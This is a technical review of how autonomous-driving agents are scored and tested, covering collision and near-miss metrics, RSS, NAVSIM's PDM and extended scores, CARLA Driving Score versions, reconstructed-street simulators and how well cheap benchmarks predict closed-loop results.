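Many evaluators count only at-fault collisions, which requires a rule for fault. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues) lists three cases that count against the agent: hitting something stationary, hitting anything with the front of the car, and a side collision while the agent's car is in a junction or across several lanes. The rule ignores most collisions from behind because NAVSIM's other cars repeat their recorded motion. If the agent slows down where the human driver did not, the recorded car behind will drive into it. However, this also excuses an agent that brakes hard for no reason in front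 of a close follower. The rule for frontal collisions can wrongly blame the agent when another car cuts in too tightly and touches its front bumper.

Labelling errors also cause false alarms. Before Dauner and colleagues filtered the data, the human drivers in the recordings scored 99.4 out of 100 on the collision check, although they presumably did not crash once every few hundred scenes. Dauner and colleagues found that misplaced object outlines often caused these failures, and they removed scenes in which the human driver's overall score was below 80.

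A collision count also doesn't measure severity. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 50 km/h has 25 times the energy of the same car at 10 km/h. Benchmarks mostly grade collisions by what the car hits, not by speed. NAVSIM gives half marks for one at-fault collision with a static object such as a traffic cone, and none for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. Touching a parked car at walking pace therefore scores the same as a high-speed crash. An evaluator could also record the relative speed at contact, but would still have to treat a cyclist differently from a lorry.

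### Near-misses

A good agent may drive a long way between collisions, so evaluators also measure close calls, which are more frequent. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if both continued as they are. For a car following another in the same lane, it is

TTC = d / (v_r − v_f)

where d is the gap, v_r the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. If the gap is 15 metres, the rear car drives at 10 m/s and the front car at 5 m/s, the TTC is three seconds. NAVSIM extends the ego vehicle's motion in a straight line from each point of the planned path, and fails the plan if this leads to a collision within 0.9 seconds. In a bend, the straight line can run into a parked car that the ego vehicle is already steering past. TTC also misses tailgating. A car two metres behind another at the same speed has a closing speed of zero, so its TTC is infinite.

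Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths better. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the other entering it. Unlike TTC, it needs no assumption about what would have happened next. But a car that rolls up behind a pedestrian at walking pace can have a short PET even though it could stop at once. A car that brakes hard, stops just short of a cyclist and drives on three seconds later has a PET of more than three seconds, which doesn't reveal the near-miss.

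### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for safe distances and fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

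The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the rear car keeps accelerating at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 m/s. The rear car takes one second to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 1 = 11 metres while responding and 144/8 = 18 metres while braking, and the front car needs 100/16 = 6.25 metres to stop. The safe distance is 11 + 18 − 6.25 = 22.75 metres, so the tailgater two metres behind is much too close. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would fall to 13.75 metres. The result depends heavily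 on these parameters, which the evaluator has to choose.

RSS separates being too close from being at fault. If another driver cuts in ten metres ahead, the gap is unsafe, but the ego vehicle is not to blame as long as it responds properly. Here, that means braking at b_min or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. Fault depends on who created the danger and how the other side responded, so an agent that responded properly would not be at fault under RSS, even in a frontal collision that would count as its fault under NAVSIM's rule. RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with a restricted view.

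As a metric, the distance formula raises many alarms in dense traffic, where people routinely follow more closely than the distance it gives. It also misses some dangers, because a front car that hits a wall stops faster than any b_max based on braking.

### Traffic rules, road edges, progress and comfort

Traffic infractions include running a red light or a stop sign and driving on the wrong side of the road. Counting red-light violations requires reliable records of what the lights showed. Dauner and colleagues tried a red-light check for NAVSIM but left it out because it often flagged human drivers for infractions they had not committed. In the first version of NAVSIM, an agent can therefore run a red light without losing points if nothing else goes wrong.

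NAVSIM counts a car as off the road if any corner of its outline is outside the lanes, junctions and parking areas. The outline is somewhat larger than the car, which contributes to false alarms. The human drivers scored only 97.0 on this check before filtering. The check also misses a car in the oncoming lane, because that lane is still road.

Progress metrics measure how far the agent gets. CARLA uses route completion, the percentage of the route's length that the agent covers. NAVSIM divides the agent's progress over four seconds by an estimate of how far it could safely have gone, taken from the candidate paths of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. If PDM-Closed finds a safe path of 20 metres and the agent covers 15, it scores 0.75. An agent may lose points for letting a pedestrian cross first. The score has no speed-limit check, so an agent loses no points for getting further by speeding.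 In NAVSIM's filtered training scenes, human drivers passed every safety check but averaged 88.0 for progress, so their total was 94.9.

Comfort metrics set limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These limits can penalise an agent for braking hard for a child but not for driving steadily into danger. A baseline that kept its speed and direction scored 100 for comfort in the same training scenes and 22.4 overall. Current agents also have nearly identical comfort scores. All eight that Wang and colleagues compared scored at least 99.9. NAVSIM's second version adds "extended comfort", which compares successive plans and penalises abrupt changes between them. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists extended comfort scores as far apart as 70.9 and 87.2.

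Closed-loop metrics are not always strongly correlated with each other. Codevilla and colleagues tested 45 networks and found that the share of trips completed had a correlation of 0.80 with the average share of the distance covered, and 0.77 with the kilometres driven between infractions. The correlation between distance covered and kilometres between infractions was only 0.44. They used trip completion as their main outcome because it correlated well with both other metrics, but advised measuring several. Anyone who combines distance and infractions into one score has to decide how much extra distance makes up for an extra infraction.

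### The Driving Score

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents in the CARLA simulator, multiplies the two. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the Driving Score for route i is

DSᵢ = Rᵢ · Πⱼ pⱼ^nⱼ

where Rᵢ is the percentage of the route completed, pⱼ the penalty factor for infractions of type j, and nⱼ the number of such infractions. An agent that completes the route but hits one vehicle (factor 0.60) and runs one red light (0.70) scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

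This formula is no longer the current one. CARLA changed it in March 2025 with version 2.1, because teams had found that ending a run early could raise the score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give the new formula as

DSᵢ = Rᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼ·nⱼ)

with a coefficient cⱼ for each type of infraction. The same drive now scores 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 47.6.

| Infraction | Factor in version 2.0 | Coefficient in version 2.1 | Equivalent factor for one infraction in 2.1 |
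|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Both formulas penalize a single infraction almost equally, but the new one penalizes repeated infractions much less. An agent that completes the route and runs ten red lights scores 2.8 points in version 2.0 and 20 in version 2.1. Each further infraction takes off fewer points than the last because the sum is in the denominator, although CARLA describes the new penalty as linear. An agent can still score higher by stopping early than by completing the route. Driving half the route perfectly and then stopping scores 50, while completing it with one collision and one red light scores 47.6.

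In both versions, distance driven off the road does not count as progress, and the agent loses points for driving much slower than nearby traffic. Some benchmarks that use the Driving Score treat slow driving differently. Bench2Drive, for example, has 220 short routes in CARLA and still multiplies factors as in version 2.0, but its own protocol reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. Wang and colleagues cite scores for the agent Hydra-NeXt of 65.89 with penalties for slow driving and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's protocol. A published Driving Score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version and protocol.

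### The PDM Score and its extension

NAVSIM's PDM Score (PDMS) rates a single four-second plan. It combines checks for no at-fault collision (NC), staying in the drivable area (DAC), ego progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), each between 0 and 1:

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

A zero in either NC or DAC makes the whole score zero. The other three metrics form a weighted average. Benchmarks usually report the result multiplied by 100.

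An agent that passes both gates, makes full progress and drives comfortably but fails the time-to-collision check scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 7/12, or 0.58. An agent that stands still and passes all the other checks scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, which is also 7/12. In *FlowR2A*, Li and colleagues argue that a single score is too coarse to learn from, because a zero could mean either a collision or standing still. Standing still normally scores 7/12 under this formula, not zero, but their objection holds because 7/12 can mean either excessive caution or a near-miss.

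Standing still is often right, for instance in a queue. When a scene leaves little room for progress, NAVSIM's scorer discards low or negative progress values. Dauner and colleagues give the example of scenes where the estimated upper bound on progress is below five metres, but they don't say what value replaces the discarded ones. If the replacement is 1, an agent that waits in a queue and passes every other check gets a perfect score.

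NAVSIM's second version uses the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS). Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it with two more gates, for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). Lane keeping (LK), extended comfort (EC) and history comfort (HC), which also covers the car's recent motion, replace the old comfort term:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

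With these weights, the two agents from the example would tie again, at 11/16, if they passed all the new checks.

The extended score also spares an agent a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes this filter for each check m as

filterₘ(agent, human) = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(agent) otherwise

The formula uses the filtered values in place of the agent's own. If the human driver crossed into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped van, the agent is not penalized for doing the same. The filter also removes false alarms that affected both the human and the agent. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), it applies to every check except extended comfort, but only in scenes from real recordings, not in the synthetic ones that NAVSIM's second version adds. Because the filter covers progress, an agent that stands still where the human also made no progress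 gets full marks for it.

The filter can hide real mistakes because it depends only on whether the human failed a check, not on how or why. If a labelling error makes the human appear to hit a car that isn't there, the agent could hit a real pedestrian in that scene and still get full marks on the collision check. A partial violation by the human doesn't trigger the filter. Driving direction, for example, can score 0, ½ or 1. If the human scores ½ and the agent scores 0, the agent keeps its 0, which makes the whole score zero.

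Extended scores from different papers may not be comparable. *WA-JEPA* explains that the current official code recalculates the total after applying the filter, and *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before this correction with an asterisk. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* describes another version for the foundation's own driving software, which uses different inputs and omits NAVSIM's final step of combining scenes.

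### Averaging before or after multiplying

Papers usually list an agent's average on each check next to its total score. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns that multiplying these averages does not give the PDM Score, because NAVSIM calculates the score for each scene and then takes the mean.

Suppose an agent drives perfectly in one scene but hits a car and leaves the road in another. The scenes score 1 and 0, so the true mean is 0.5. The averages for NC and DAC are also both 0.5. Even if the weighted part were 1 in both scenes, multiplying the averages would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, because this counts the bad scene twice, once for each gate.

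Published results show the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, UniAD averages 97.8 for NC, 91.9 for DAC, 92.9 for TTC and 78.8 for progress. With comfort at 100, applying the formula to these averages gives 79.3, but UniAD's actual score is 83.4. The error can also change a ranking. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2, two recent end-to-end agents, have actual scores of 91.6 and 92.0, but their averages give 90.9 and 90.3, which reverses their order. According to CARLA, the overall Driving Score is likewise not the product of average route completion and average penalty.

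### Gates, weights, priorities and profiles

Multiplied gates stop an agent from making up for a crash with progress in the same scene, but averaging over scenes lets progress in other scenes make up for it. One more percentage point of progress in each of the 12,146 test scenes adds about 0.42 points to the average PDM Score, while a scene that drops from a perfect score to zero subtracts 0.008. An agent that makes this extra progress could therefore collide in about fifty more scenes and keep the same average score.

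A weighted sum allows this trade within a single scene. If NAVSIM added the collision check to its sum with a weight of 5 instead of multiplying by it, a plan that hit a pedestrian, and therefore also failed the time-to-collision check, could still score 7/17, or 0.41. Weighted sums are easy to check, though, because applying the weights to an agent's average metrics gives the same result as averaging its per-scene scores.

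The weights are hard to justify. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse criticises the fixed weights in a Waymo challenge for simulated road users. The challenge is supposed to reward realistic behaviour, but half of the score depends on collisions and departures from the road, and some of the collisions counted are false ones caused by labelling errors.

A strict priority order avoids weights. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) develops this approach. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of importance, and each rule measures how badly a drive violates it. A drive that does worse on one rule can be preferable only if it does better on a more important one. With a complete order, the evaluator compares two drives on the top rule first and moves to the next only if they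 tie. The order can also be partial. If a rulebook does not rank lane keeping against progress, it gives no preference between crossing a line to pass a van and waiting behind it.

This works well for choosing between two paths in one scene, but less well for comparing agents over thousands of scenes. Agents rarely have the same number of collisions, so a difference of one, perhaps due to chance, can decide the ranking, and the lower rules rarely affect it. An agent that never moves could also come first, since it would have few if any at-fault collisions. The evaluator can treat small differences as ties, but then two agents can each tie with a third without tying with each other. For example, if differences of up to two collisions count as ties, an agent with 12 collisions ties with agents that have 10 and 14, but the agent with 10 beats the agent with 14.

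The method of combining metrics into a score matters when comparing SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2. SafeDrive scores higher on collisions (99.5 against 98.5), drivable area (99.0 against 98.4) and time to collision (97.2 against 95.0), while SparseDriveV2 scores higher on progress (88.6 against 84.3).

| Method | SafeDrive | SparseDriveV2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM Score | 91.6 | 92.0 | SparseDriveV2 |
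| Weighted sum of the four checks, equal weights | 95.0 | 95.1 | SparseDriveV2 |
| Weighted sum, progress at half weight | 96.5 | 96.1 | SafeDrive |
| Strict priority, collisions first | 99.5 | 98.5 | SafeDrive |
| Profile without a total | better on three checks | better on one check | neither |

Closed-loop results favour SparseDriveV2 more clearly. On Bench2Drive, it completed 70.0% of routes without an infraction, against 42.4% for SafeDrive, and had a Driving Score of 89.2 against 66.8. SafeDrive led on NAVSIM's safety checks but not on these longer drives. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's low score partly to penalties for slow driving, but the protocol used for these results excludes such penalties from the Driving Score, so the cause is uncertain.

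Publishing a profile means reporting every metric without a total. The evaluator then ranks one agent above another only if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. This rule can still eliminate most agents. Of the eight that Wang and colleagues compared, six do worse on all four checks than at least one other agent. That leaves SafeDrive and DriveSuprim, which has the highest progress score, 91.3. To choose between them, the evaluator must judge how much progress is worth a given loss of safety. A total would have set that trade-off through its weights, whether or not they match people's judgement.

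## Choosing a test that any agent can take

Besides choosing a scoring formula, a test's organisers decide what agents may see, how they learn the route, how the simulator turns a planned path into motion and how other cars behave. Any of these decisions can favour one design over another, and together they determine which failures the test can detect.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Changing only the rules of a benchmark can change an agent's score. On Bench2Drive, Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the strict protocol, which penalises slow driving, and 73.86 under the lenient one. *Hydra-NeXt* (2025) notes that the lenient protocol's longer time limit also makes the routes easier to complete. SafeDrive scores 66.77 under the lenient protocol, about seven points behind Hydra-NeXt, but comparing that result with Hydra-NeXt's strict score would put SafeDrive slightly ahead.

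An evaluator can't correct for this by adding eight points to every strict score. In the results that Wang and colleagues compiled, UniAD's score rises from 37.72 under the strict protocol to 45.81 under the lenient one, while VAD's rises only from 39.42 to 42.35, which reverses their order. These figures come from different papers, and scores for the same agent vary by about five points between runs, so chance may explain part of the difference between these gains.

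Sensors affect the score too. NAVSIM offers every agent eight cameras, a laser scan, up to three past frames and the car's own speed and acceleration. In *NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) trained the agent TransFuser with different subsets of these inputs. Its PDM Score was 83.3 to 84.4 with a 140-degree front view and 80.3 with a single 60-degree camera. Maps and exact positions can matter more than cameras. *SimScale* (2025) points out that the rule-based planner PDM-Closed receives the true positions of other road users on NAVSIM's leaderboard, while other agents have to estimate them from sensor data. PDM-Closed's score is therefore useful as a reference but doesn't belong in the same ranking.

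An agent may receive its route as a command such as "left", as a series of points to drive through, or not at all. NAVSIM derives its command from the road map, so the command doesn't reveal the human driver's path. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven agents with differing route inputs in *Lao Siji*. One received target points from the recorded route. Another, the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, has no route input, so the researchers passed the turn command to the input it uses for a driver's intention to turn. A low score for openpilot may therefore reflect missing route information as well as poor driving.

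Agents also differ in what they output, and Guan and colleagues note that this affects which metrics an evaluator can apply. NAVSIM accepts only a planned path. An agent that outputs pedal and steering commands for the present moment can't take the test as it is, because it would need a new image for every step of the next four seconds, which NAVSIM doesn't provide.

If agents output paths, a controller has to follow them, and it can distort the results even if every agent uses the same one. The controller in AlpaSim, a simulator made by NVIDIA, tracks positions and has no penalty for steering. When a plan required harder braking than the brakes could provide, the controller steered instead and spun the car. This happened in 32 of 433 scenes when Gao and colleagues gave the controller unprocessed plans from their agent, Lao Siji. They added a layer that turns each plan into one the car can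 follow. An evaluator who stores both the plan and the resulting motion can at least tell whether the plan or the controller caused a failure.

NAVSIM and several other simulators calculate the car's motion with the kinematic bicycle model:

dx/dt = v·cos θ,  dy/dt = v·sin θ,  dθ/dt = v·tan δ / L,  dv/dt = a

Here x and y are the car's position, θ its heading, v its speed, δ the steering angle, L the distance between the axles and a the acceleration. The model has no term for tyre grip. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with L = 2.8 metres and a steering angle of 10 degrees, the modelled car turns at 1.26 radians a second, with a sideways acceleration of 25 m/s², about two and a half times gravity. An ordinary car would start to slide long before reaching that acceleration. Unless the simulator limits the steering, an emergency swerve that succeeds in the test can fail on the road.

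A simulator can also pause while an agent computes its next move, but real traffic keeps moving. At 72 km/h, a car covers ten metres in half a second. The rules should therefore set a deadline for each decision and specify the computer. Lao Siji makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and takes a median of 0.042 seconds on a single graphics card. The median doesn't show how long the slowest decisions take, and those matter most if they come in complicated scenes.

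Finally, the rules have to account for chance. NAVSIM gives a deterministic agent the same score every time, but the score also depends on randomness in training. Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser with three random seeds and got 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. In their comparison of four camera-based designs, the scores ranged only from 83.4 to 84.0, so the order of those four is weak evidence that one design is better than another. In a closed-loop simulator, the evaluator can give every agent the same starting conditions and seeds, but the traffic will still differ once the agents act differently.

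### Scoring a single plan

NAVSIM requires the least computation of the tests considered here. The agent receives sensor data from one moment of a real drive and returns a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then moves the car along this path in a top-down view made of boxes and road outlines, at ten steps a second, while other road users repeat their recorded motion. Because the agent plans only once, the simulator does not have to render new images, and an evaluator can score thousands of scenes in parallel.

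Most recorded driving is too easy to distinguish good agents from bad ones. In the unfiltered recordings, an agent that kept its speed and direction constant scored 79, while the human drivers scored 91. Dauner and colleagues therefore removed every scene in which this agent scored above 80, along with the scenes in which the human scored poorly. The agent's score dropped to 22 and the human's rose to 95. The remaining scenes contain more turns, so a NAVSIM score doesn't estimate how an agent would do on an average trip.

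NAVSIM uses real images, but its treatment of other road users is less realistic. If the agent cuts in closely in front of another car, that car carries on as recorded, although a real driver might have braked or swerved. NAVSIM also starts every plan from the human driver's position, so it can't test whether an agent would recover after drifting out of its lane.

### Adding views from other positions

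NAVSIM's second version partly fills this gap. The agent plans once from the real images and then again from synthetic images, which show the street four seconds later from several places the car might have reached. Cao and colleagues call this procedure pseudo-simulation. Other vehicles now react to the traffic ahead of them according to the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians still repeat their recorded motion.

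Cao and colleagues prepare the images in advance with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and can draw it from new viewpoints. They place the viewpoints around the position the human driver reached, up to two metres to either side at half-metre intervals, and five metres apart along the road. The combined score gives most weight to views close to where the agent's own first plan ended:

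score = s₁ · (Σᵢ wᵢ·sᵢ) / (Σᵢ wᵢ), with wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / (2σ²))

Here s₁ is the score of the first plan, sᵢ the score of the plan made from view i, xᵢ the position of that view and x̂ the end point of the first plan. The default for σ² is 0.1. With distances in metres, a view 0.1 metres from the end point has a weight of 0.95, and a view 0.4 metres away has a weight of 0.45. If these were the only two views, and the agent drove perfectly from the nearer one but crashed from the other, the second-stage score would be 0.95/1.40 = 0.68. With a first-stage score of 0.9, the total would be 0.61.

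This procedure needs about a sixth as many interactions with the simulator as a closed-loop test. It shows whether an agent can recover from a small deviation, but two consecutive plans are too few to reveal errors that build up over a minute. Cao and colleagues discard starting positions that are off the road, in a collision or in breach of a traffic rule, so the test doesn't measure recovery from serious mistakes. Because the weights are relative, an agent that ends up far from every view still gets a full second-stage score from the nearest one.

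According to *SimScale*, developers report the extended score, EPDMS, on both navtest, which has 12,146 real scenes and a single stage, and navhard, which has 244 difficult scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones. Scores from the two procedures aren't comparable, even though they have the same name.

### Driving whole routes in CARLA

On Bench2Drive, the agent drives complete routes in the CARLA simulator, which draws new images as the car moves, and other cars respond to what it does. The routes cover 44 kinds of interaction with traffic. This can reveal failures that a four-second plan can't show, such as waiting forever for a gap, getting into the wrong lane for the next turn or gradually leaving the road. Testing one agent takes hours.

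CARLA renders its images with a game engine, so developers usually have to train an agent on them before testing it. The Bench2Drive version of Hydra-NeXt learned from two million frames of an automated expert driving in CARLA. A Bench2Drive score therefore shows how well a design can learn to drive in CARLA, and the network that a manufacturer would put into a car may never have been tested there. Even an agent that drives flawlessly in CARLA could fail on real images or, as Aich and colleagues point out, on potholes and brick roads, which CARLA doesn't simulate.

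The traffic is artificial as well. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *DriveE2E* that most CARLA scenarios are set up by hand. They rebuilt 15 Beijing junctions in the simulator and filled them with 800 traffic scenes recorded by roadside cameras. However, the cars in these scenes follow their recorded paths and don't react to the agent. Yu and colleagues explain that simulating reactions for so many road users would be slow, and that existing models of reactive traffic can become unstable at busy junctions. Anyone running a closed-loop test currently has to choose between realistic traffic that ignores the agent and responsive traffic that may behave unlike real drivers.

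### Emergencies in rebuilt streets: NeuroNCAP

Some simulators rebuild real streets from recordings, so an agent trained on real images can drive there without retraining. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural radiance field, a network trained to reproduce a recorded scene that can also render it from other positions. At each step, the simulator renders the camera images, the agent plans a path, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and the car moves.

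The researchers turned 14 nuScenes recordings into emergencies. They removed all moving road users and put one of them on a collision course with the agent's car, either standing in its lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. If the car kept its speed and steering, it would crash after about four seconds. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes. The score was

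5 if the car avoided the collision, and 4 · max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ) otherwise

where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ the impact speed if the agent had done nothing. An agent that halved the impact speed got 2 points.

They tested UniAD with and without its final step, which shifts the planned path away from other road users, and did the same for VAD after adding a similar step to it. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that brakes the car whenever the agent's own perception detects an object in front of it less than two seconds away.

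| Agent | Average score | Collisions: standing | Collisions: head-on | Collisions: crossing | Collisions: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without final step | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD with final step | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD without final step | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD with final step | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
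| Braking rule, UniAD's perception | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Braking rule, VAD's perception | 2.67 | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |

When VAD planned its own path, it hit a standing obstacle in 96.2% of runs. The braking rule, using VAD's perception, hit it in only 6.0%, so VAD had detected the obstacle but failed to avoid it. Open-loop testing did not reveal this weakness, because VAD's planned paths led to collisions in only 0.11% of cases on the original recordings. Perception may explain more of the failures with crossing vehicles, because VAD detected only 64% of those vehicles at 15 to 25 metres.

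The score measures more than the collision rate does. UniAD with its final step and the braking rule with VAD's perception both crashed in 68.7% of runs. But the rule scored 2.67 and UniAD 1.84, mainly because the rule reduced the impact speed. The final step helped both agents on average, but sometimes it steered the car into the obstacle.

To check image realism, Ljungbergh and colleagues gave the agents real and rendered images of the same moments. With rendered images, UniAD's displacement error after three seconds rose from 1.16 to 1.24 metres, and its detection score hardly changed. VAD was affected slightly more. Its error rose from 1.01 to 1.16 metres, and its detection score fell from 0.449 to 0.413. These results are encouraging, but the images show views from the recorded path. The renderer produces visible errors far from that path and very close to other objects, where a car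 is just before a crash.

NeuroNCAP also has no pedestrians, because the renderer can't handle objects that change shape, and the other vehicle never reacts. The score counts only collisions, so an agent that swerves onto the pavement can get full marks. Every scenario calls for an emergency manoeuvre, so an agent loses little by often braking for no reason. Ljungbergh and colleagues describe a good result as necessary but not sufficient. UniAD and VAD date from 2023, and newer agents may do better.

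### Longer drives in rebuilt streets: HUGSIM and AlpaSim

Other simulators of this type cover more ordinary driving. *HUGSIM* (2024) describes over 400 scenarios, built by Gaussian splatting from more than 70 recordings in four datasets. AlpaSim also renders new images at every step. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim checks for collisions and road departures with a separate 3D surface and map, so a blurred image can mislead the agent but doesn't make these checks less accurate.

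Gao and colleagues tested agents in 433 AlpaSim scenes in which other road users repeated their recorded motion. An agent scored zero if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed four metres or more from its route. Otherwise it scored min(p/0.8, 1), where p is its progress divided by the human driver's. For example, an agent that made 60% of the human's progress scored 0.75.

The seven agents also drove on HUGSIM, where openpilot had the best time-to-collision results and would have ranked first if the test had reported only collisions. However, it often stopped and completed only 22% of its routes on average, so its total score was the lowest.

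An agent may also drive badly in a reconstructed street because the images look wrong. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) measures this by running several kinds of agents with both AlpaSim's usual renderer and a model that generates images, while keeping the traffic, physics and starting conditions the same. Any consistent difference in driving must come from the images. If two agents swap ranks when the renderer changes, the test can't rank them.

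### Test tracks and public roads

Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, so the result applies to the complete vehicle, and the evaluator doesn't need access to the software. Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, assesses collision avoidance with scenarios that end in a crash unless the car reacts. It gives full marks for avoiding the crash and partial marks for reducing the impact speed. The other road user follows a fixed course, as in NeuroNCAP. Such tests show whether a car can handle a known emergency on a clear track, but not whether it would notice the danger in a crowded street or negotiate with other drivers.

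Testing on public roads requires no assumptions about images or other people, but it is expensive and risky. No two agents meet the same traffic, so one may do better only because it drove in easier places. Topan, Anand and colleagues warn in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* that driving data with too many motorway miles can't support a claim about urban junctions. Serious accidents are too rare for a test fleet to measure directly.

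Researchers can still use road drives to check a simulator. Topan and colleagues recommend rerunning a recorded drive in simulation, with the same vehicle, software and sensor inputs, and treating any difference in the outcome as a measure of the simulator's error. NVIDIA sells simulation technology, but this check could also count against its own products. *Cam2Sim* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a 450-metre residential street in Munich, between a real drive by an automated research car and two simulated versions, one with CARLA's own images and one with images rendered by Gaussian splatting. Agreement on one quiet street with a 30 km/h limit would be weak evidence that a simulator is accurate at a busy junction.

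### How well cheap tests predict costly ones

Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 agents, eight of which had both a PDM Score from NAVSIM and a Driving Score from Bench2Drive's lenient protocol.

| Agent | PDM Score | NAVSIM collision check | NAVSIM progress | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
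| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. For the eight agents, the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. The two tests order only three of the 28 pairs of agents differently.

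Among the separate checks, progress predicted the Driving Score best, with a correlation of 0.83. Some correlation is expected because the Driving Score includes route completion. The correlation was 0.71 for staying in the drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The last figure isn't evidence that collisions are unimportant on Bench2Drive, because all eight agents scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that check, which leaves little to rank them by. Without SafeDrive, its correlation rises to 0.67. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying the collision, drivable-area and progress checks predicts the ranking as well as the full PDM Score does. Adding the drivable-area and progress checks works equally well, which suggests that eight agents are too few to tell such formulas apart.

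SafeDrive is the main exception, with the third-best PDM Score but only the fifth-best Driving Score. Penalties for slow driving can't explain this, because they don't count under the lenient protocol. Wang and colleagues also blame timeouts caused by excessive caution, but SafeDrive's progress on NAVSIM was the third highest of the eight. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 made less progress there and still beat SafeDrive on Bench2Drive. Finding out what went wrong would take a list of SafeDrive's infractions and unfinished routes.

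The correlation of 0.90 is also very uncertain. With eight agents, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The scores come from several papers, often from an agent's own developers, and most of the Driving Scores are from single runs. SafeDrive trails Hydra-NeXt by seven points, but scores can vary by five points between runs. The agents also differ in sensors, network size and training data. If they all needed separate training for CARLA, each agent's two scores come from two different networks of the same design.

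Wang and colleagues contrast this result with displacement error, for which they report a correlation of −0.36 with the Driving Score across seven agents. However, the squared rank differences in their published figures add up to 64, which gives ρ = 1 − 384/336 = −0.14. Without TCP, which has by far the largest error and the lowest Driving Score, the correlation is +0.37, so larger errors tend to go with better driving among the other six. The corrected value strengthens their conclusion that displacement error is a poor guide. However, only three agents appear in both comparisons, and the displacement comparison used the strict protocol, so its correlation isn't directly comparable with the 0.90.

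Dauner and colleagues, who developed NAVSIM, compared 151 planners and found that its PDM Score correlated better with closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. The correlation improved when they shortened the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to four, which suggests that the PDM Score predicts the next few seconds better than longer drives. Cao and colleagues later tested 83 planners and found a linear correlation with closed-loop results of 0.83 for a single-stage procedure similar to NAVSIM's first version, and 0.89 for the two-stage procedure.

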